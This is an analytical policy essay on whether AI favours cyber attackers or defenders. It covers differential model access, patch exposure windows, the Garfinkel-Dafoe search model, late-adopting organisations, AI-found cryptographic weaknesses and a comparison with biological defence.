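In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) declines to give a single answer on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. If AI made everything in cybersecurity cheaper, he notes, defenders might benefit more because they spend more, but attackers could use their savings to attack more often. A longer companion study, CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examines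 nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and lists 44 effects that AI could have.

### Finding a flaw and repairing it

AI agents can do both jobs, as DARPA's contest showed, but many of their patches stop a crash without removing the flaw behind it.

Lohn argues that attackers need originality but can usually try again after a mistake. Defenders have many simple tasks, such as adjusting settings and checking alerts, and a mistake in one can do as much damage as an attack. AI developers get more credit for new abilities than for consistency, so Lohn wants funders and benchmark designers to reward models that do simple work without errors.

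Some flaws are also hard to repair, even when a model understands them well. Lohn gives the example of hardware flaws, where faster discovery could overwhelm defenders. The skills attackers use are most useful to defenders in ordinary code with an active maintainer, who can check a patch before releasing it.

### How long a head start lasts

New AI abilities do not automatically reach defenders first. A 2025 proposal for differential access described three levels of access. Developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, sometimes by releasing open-weight models. They would check who was using riskier abilities and limit the most dangerous ones to a few trusted defenders. The choice of defenders would depend on how much other people rely on them and whether they could use the tools safely.

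This goes further than ordinary safeguards, because developers would have to help defenders adopt the tools as well as keep attackers out. Even the strictest level gives some defenders access, because refusing everyone would leave defenders exposed to attackers who had stolen a model or built their own.

Project Glasswing began close to the strictest level. OpenAI later chose a mixture of levels for its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

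Defenders lose their head start when attackers get a comparable model, and an open-weight release gives one to all attackers at once. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that AISI and its US counterpart tested together. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. But the first closed model to complete AISI's 32-step range did so only in April, so an open-weight model could sometimes manage such an attack about three months later.

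Defenders kept a larger lead on a harder test, which used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most capable closed models managed to run any code they chose in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. Defenders' head start may therefore last much longer for well-maintained software than for small, weakly defended networks.

An attacker with an ordinary account would also face the American models' safeguards, which the testers had disabled. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may therefore find a weaker model more useful if the stronger ones refuse to help.

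Attackers may not wait for open-weight models to catch up. When Glasswing began, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimated that attackers would have similar abilities within a year. Kapko (2026) reports in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* that the team saw the first signs of this after about five months. One attacker used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at a single company in under ten hours. Unit 42's Sam Rubin estimated that this would have taken at least ten days before AI.

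Unit 42 believes the advantage has moved from defenders to attackers. A year earlier, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had concluded that AI had historically helped defenders but that future models could reverse this. Unit 42's warning deserves attention because it investigates real intrusions, though its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against them. Faster attacks show that attackers have gained, but not that they have gained more than defenders. Unit 42's evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that defenders had less time than it expected.

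Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in an open letter in August that organisations had only months to prepare. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes a hopeful passage from the letter about using "the defenders' window" to make the digital world much more secure.

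A head start of a few months is enough only if defenders can review a flaw, repair it and install the patch in that time. If those steps take 60, 90 and 20 days, or 170 in total, a six-month head start leaves about ten days to spare, while a four-month one ends 50 days too soon. Many open-source repairs take longer than this, as Project Glasswing's backlog shows.

### Defenders without access

Giving some defenders early access means making others wait. Starting with the makers of widely used software makes sense because their patches protect everyone who installs them. Small businesses and schools with no security staff will usually come last, although the PaperCut attack showed that schools can be easy targets.

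People can also lose access because of their nationality. The US export controls that interrupted access to Mythos and Fable on 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, even one working in the United States, could use the models. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everybody. The government exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and international access to Fable resumed on 1 July.

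Defenders who relied on Fable therefore went without it for 19 days, while attackers using other models could continue. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Open-weight models are an obvious alternative because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that runs on the user's own machines. An open-weight release that ends favoured defenders' head start may also give excluded defenders their first capable tool. They would still need staff who could use it and a lot of computing power. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and is far too large for an ordinary office computer. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one precaution, alongside negotiated guarantees of access and better basic security.

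### The exposure window

Early access protects users only if they install the resulting patches in time. Measured from the day a patch comes out, a user's exposure window is:

**time to installed patch − time to working exploit**

If the answer is negative, the window is zero.

Suppose a company takes 20 days to install a patch and attackers take 30 days to develop an exploit. The company finishes ten days before the attackers do, so it has no exposure window. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the window becomes 19 days. Halving the company's installation time to ten days would still leave it exposed for nine days.

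In this example, the company stays safe as the attackers' time falls from 30 days to 20, but each day they save after that adds a day of exposure. Attackers could therefore get faster for some time without much visible effect, and then become much more dangerous to the same company.

The effect also depends on how quickly an organisation installs patches. One that takes three days would go from no exposure to two days of exposure, and one that takes 60 days would go from 30 days to 59.

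In the PaperCut attack, the first known break-in came four days after the software's maker published a warning. A customer who took two weeks to act on the warning would have been exposed for ten days. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

If an exploit comes before the patch, as may have happened with the PHP flaws, even someone who installs the patch immediately has already been exposed.

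Organisations were slow to install security patches long before AI agents existed. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers about two months after Microsoft released a patch. In March of the same year, the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw and updated most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers began using the flaw in May and took records on about 148 million Americans.

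Equifax needed a better list of its own software more than it needed a faster patch. AI could help companies make such lists, and Lohn expects it to help defenders understand their networks as well as install updates. This may help an ordinary company more than a model that finds new flaws would.

A long exposure window gives attackers more opportunity, but it does not always lead to a successful attack. Defenders can slow suspicious connections, or require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. They can also run powerful AI agents on large servers, while an intruder trying to avoid notice may have to use a smaller model or send little data.

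### The cost of hurried patching

Patching vulnerabilities quickly can also cause damage. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that AI was finding more flaws, which required more emergency patches. Experts considered these patches a major cause of some outages, because a rushed patch can fail when it changes a core system. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times the previous year's figure.

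Any estimate of what AI adds to defence should subtract the work lost to these outages and compare that loss with the expected loss from waiting. Suppose a company can install a patch at once, with a 2% chance of causing a one-day outage, or test it for 20 days first and reduce the chance to 0.2%. By installing it at once, the company loses an extra 0.018 days of work to outages on average. If a successful attack would stop work for ten days, the company still loses less work on average by installing at once whenever the chance of a successful attack during the wait is above about 1 in 550.

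An internet-facing server with a flaw that criminals are already using would easily pass that threshold, but a machine with no outside connection might not. A hospital would also have to count harm to patients, from an outage as well as from an attack. The NCSC's advice to patch within hours therefore makes more sense for exposed systems than for every machine.

Better tools could make the choice easier. Lohn recommends more funding for live patching, which updates a system without shutting it down. Live patching would remove planned interruptions but would not make a faulty patch safe, so defenders would still need faster ways to test patches.

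### Why more searching may eventually favour defence

Defenders would face fewer of these decisions if they could find nearly all the flaws in their software. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains how that might happen, using a simple mathematical model of what changes when attackers and defenders both invest more in looking for flaws.

Their model has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. Each side searches independently, so the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is 1 − D/N. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is therefore:

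**A × (1 − D/N)**

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If an attacker and a defender each find ten, the attacker will on average have nine that the defender doesn't know about. If each finds 50, that number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to nine, and if both find all 100, it is zero.

When both sides invest more in finding flaws, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later. At low levels of investment, the two sides mostly find different flaws, but at high levels the defender has found so many that the attacker has few left to use. Better AI can have the same effect because it lets both sides find more flaws for the same effort.

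The model rests on three assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, no new flaws appear, and the last flaw is no harder to find than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the basic pattern still holds if later flaws are harder to find. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. The three reports of the PHP fault within six weeks suggest that AI may increase this overlap.

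A less obvious but more serious problem is that the model treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it, when somebody still has to repair it. Suppose each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws, but defenders repair only 12% of those they find, the share that maintainers had patched in Glasswing's open-source work by November. Attackers could then use about 80 flaws instead of nine.

In this model, if defenders repair less than half of the flaws they find, more searching always gives attackers more usable flaws, until both sides have found everything. The 12% figure should rise as maintainers catch up, and companies often repair their own code faster. Even so, by this calculation, a defender with more discoveries than it can handle may gain more from another person to check patches than from a better search tool.

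The assumption that no new flaws appear is also unrealistic. Lohn expects AI to increase the amount and complexity of the software that defenders must protect. Woodward and Rogoyski add that people with little programming knowledge now use AI to write software, and that companies adopt some of it. Patches can introduce flaws too. If a program starts with 1,000 flaws and its developers remove 100 a month while adding 120, it will have 1,240 after a year.

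AI can also reduce the number of new flaws if developers use it before they release their code. Murphy and Stone describe how Google's AI found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, early enough for developers to fix it before release. Lohn would go further and fund software that developers can mathematically prove is secure, though so far they have done this for only a few small pieces of software and hardware.

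Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run case for defence therefore depends on defenders finding most existing flaws and catching new ones as fast as they appear. Defenders could reach that point with a small, stable program while remaining far from it with a large one that changes every week.

### Organisations that adopt defences late

Many organisations invest so little in security that improvements in defensive AI may not reach them. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations". They tend to have old software and few security staff, and often increase spending only after an attack. In the UK survey, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and 19% had trained staff in cybersecurity in the previous year.

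This neglect was sometimes rational. Skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets, so a poorly protected company could go unnoticed for years. AI makes such neglect riskier by reducing the cost of each attempted attack.

Suppose a small firm has a 5% chance of paying a £5,000 ransom, which makes an attack worth £250 on average. If the attack takes £2,000 of a skilled criminal's time, it is not worth attempting. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC report that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 with AI. At that price, attacking the small firm would be worthwhile.

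A real criminal would also have to negotiate, collect the money and avoid arrest, so the full cost would be higher than £65. Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower the risk of arrest too. Investigators often identify attackers from their working hours, habits and reused code, and an AI agent may leave fewer of these clues.

Some of the predictions Murphy and Stone made in August 2025 remain unproven. The PaperCut attack fits their account, because one attacker could reach hundreds of organisations that would hardly have been worth attacking individually. But by November 2026 the UK had seen no surge in exploited flaws to match the surge in discoveries.

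Some organisations can benefit without doing much. Apple and Google can fix the devices and services that a small company uses, and deliver the fixes through automatic updates. These updates don't cover software the company wrote for itself, or old equipment that is no longer supported. For many small organisations, a supplier that provides secure settings and installs patches may be more useful than access to a frontier model.

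Security companies and their customers often point to lower losses among firms that use AI for defence. An IBM study cited by Woodward and Rogoyski found that organisations that used it extensively saved more than $2 million per breach on average. But those organisations may also have better staff and newer systems, so the figure doesn't show what a badly protected firm would save by buying the same tools.

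### A weakness that takes years to repair

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so no ordinary patch can fix them.

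The companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. As far as anyone has said publicly, defenders found the problem before attackers did and a replacement was already available, so two of the hardest conditions for a successful defence were met.

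The difficulty is installing the new encryption methods. Organisations have to find every place where they use the old ones, and the systems at both ends of a connection must support the new ones. Some equipment cannot be updated. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US government had already moved its deadline for the change from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

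Suppose an attacker finds the same weaknesses and has a working attack by the end of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would not be exposed if they met their target. A company that finished at the end of 2029 would be exposed for two years, and a government agency that finished at the end of 2030 would be exposed for three.

Nobody knows how long it will take others to rediscover the weaknesses. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. The announcement may help others, because people now know there is something to find. A hint was enough for Dan Lorenc's team to find the PHP flaws in one night. But the companies could hardly persuade organisations to hurry without telling them there was a new reason to.

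Even a completed migration may not protect old secrets. If the weaknesses affect encryption, someone who has already copied encrypted messages could read them later.

In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster transition but set no shared deadline. Organisations with little money or staff are again likely to be the least able to move quickly, which is a particular concern for critical infrastructure.

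A weakness is much easier to deal with if it is found before anyone depends on the method. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The attack affected no system in use, so people could reconsider HAWK without replacing it anywhere. That month, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI was becoming good at breaking cryptography at an ideal time, because the world was already choosing and testing new methods (quoted in Willison, 2026).

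The December disclosure supports Green's point that it is valuable to have replacements ready, but organisations still rely on the old methods while they switch. That same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards intended as replacements. Anthropic found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Organisations may therefore have to change methods again, and Otto reports that the US advisory gives the ability to replace cryptography as much importance as its strength.

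### Software and biology compared

A long migration makes cryptography somewhat like biology, where the response to a newly discovered danger is often slow. The five premises hold to different degrees in software and biology.

| Premise | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a danger helps to remove it | Often, if somebody can check the patch | Yes for DNA screening, but a new disease needs a vaccine or treatment |
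| Defenders get the skill first | Sometimes, but perhaps only for a few months | Companies vet users of some models, but many specialised tools are already public |
| Protection arrives before the attack | Possible, especially with automatic updates | Possible for screening, unlikely for a vaccine against a new disease |
| Dangers disappear faster than new ones appear | Possible in stable programs | Unlikely, because new variants can keep appearing |
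| The most exposed people take part | Many small organisations do not | DNA companies can protect people who do nothing, but some companies may not screen |

As Murphy and Stone point out, somebody can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, but making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory. This gives defenders more time to prevent a biological attack.

Once an attack begins, defenders lose much of that advantage. A software company can start fixing a flaw when it finds it, perhaps long before any attack, but vaccine developers may not know which pathogen to prepare for until people fall ill. They must then test and manufacture the vaccine, which took much longer than designing it did for one COVID-19 vaccine.

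More investment on both sides may also fail to favour defence in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work, but they describe four conditions that together produce the pattern in their software model: an attack on a fully protected point is almost certain to fail, enough investment lets the defender protect every point, lower investment leaves gaps, and an attacker who fails at every point fails overall.

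Protecting every point is the condition biological defence is least likely to meet. There is no fixed list of possible pathogens, and a vaccine against one may not protect against another. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, missile defence probably fails the same condition, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If so, larger arsenals on both sides would continue to favour the attacker.

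Cleaner indoor air and broad-spectrum antivirals come closer to meeting the condition, because each works against many pathogens. DNA screening also comes closer, because so few companies make DNA that governments could require all of them to screen. Governments could not impose a similar requirement on every organisation that runs an old server.
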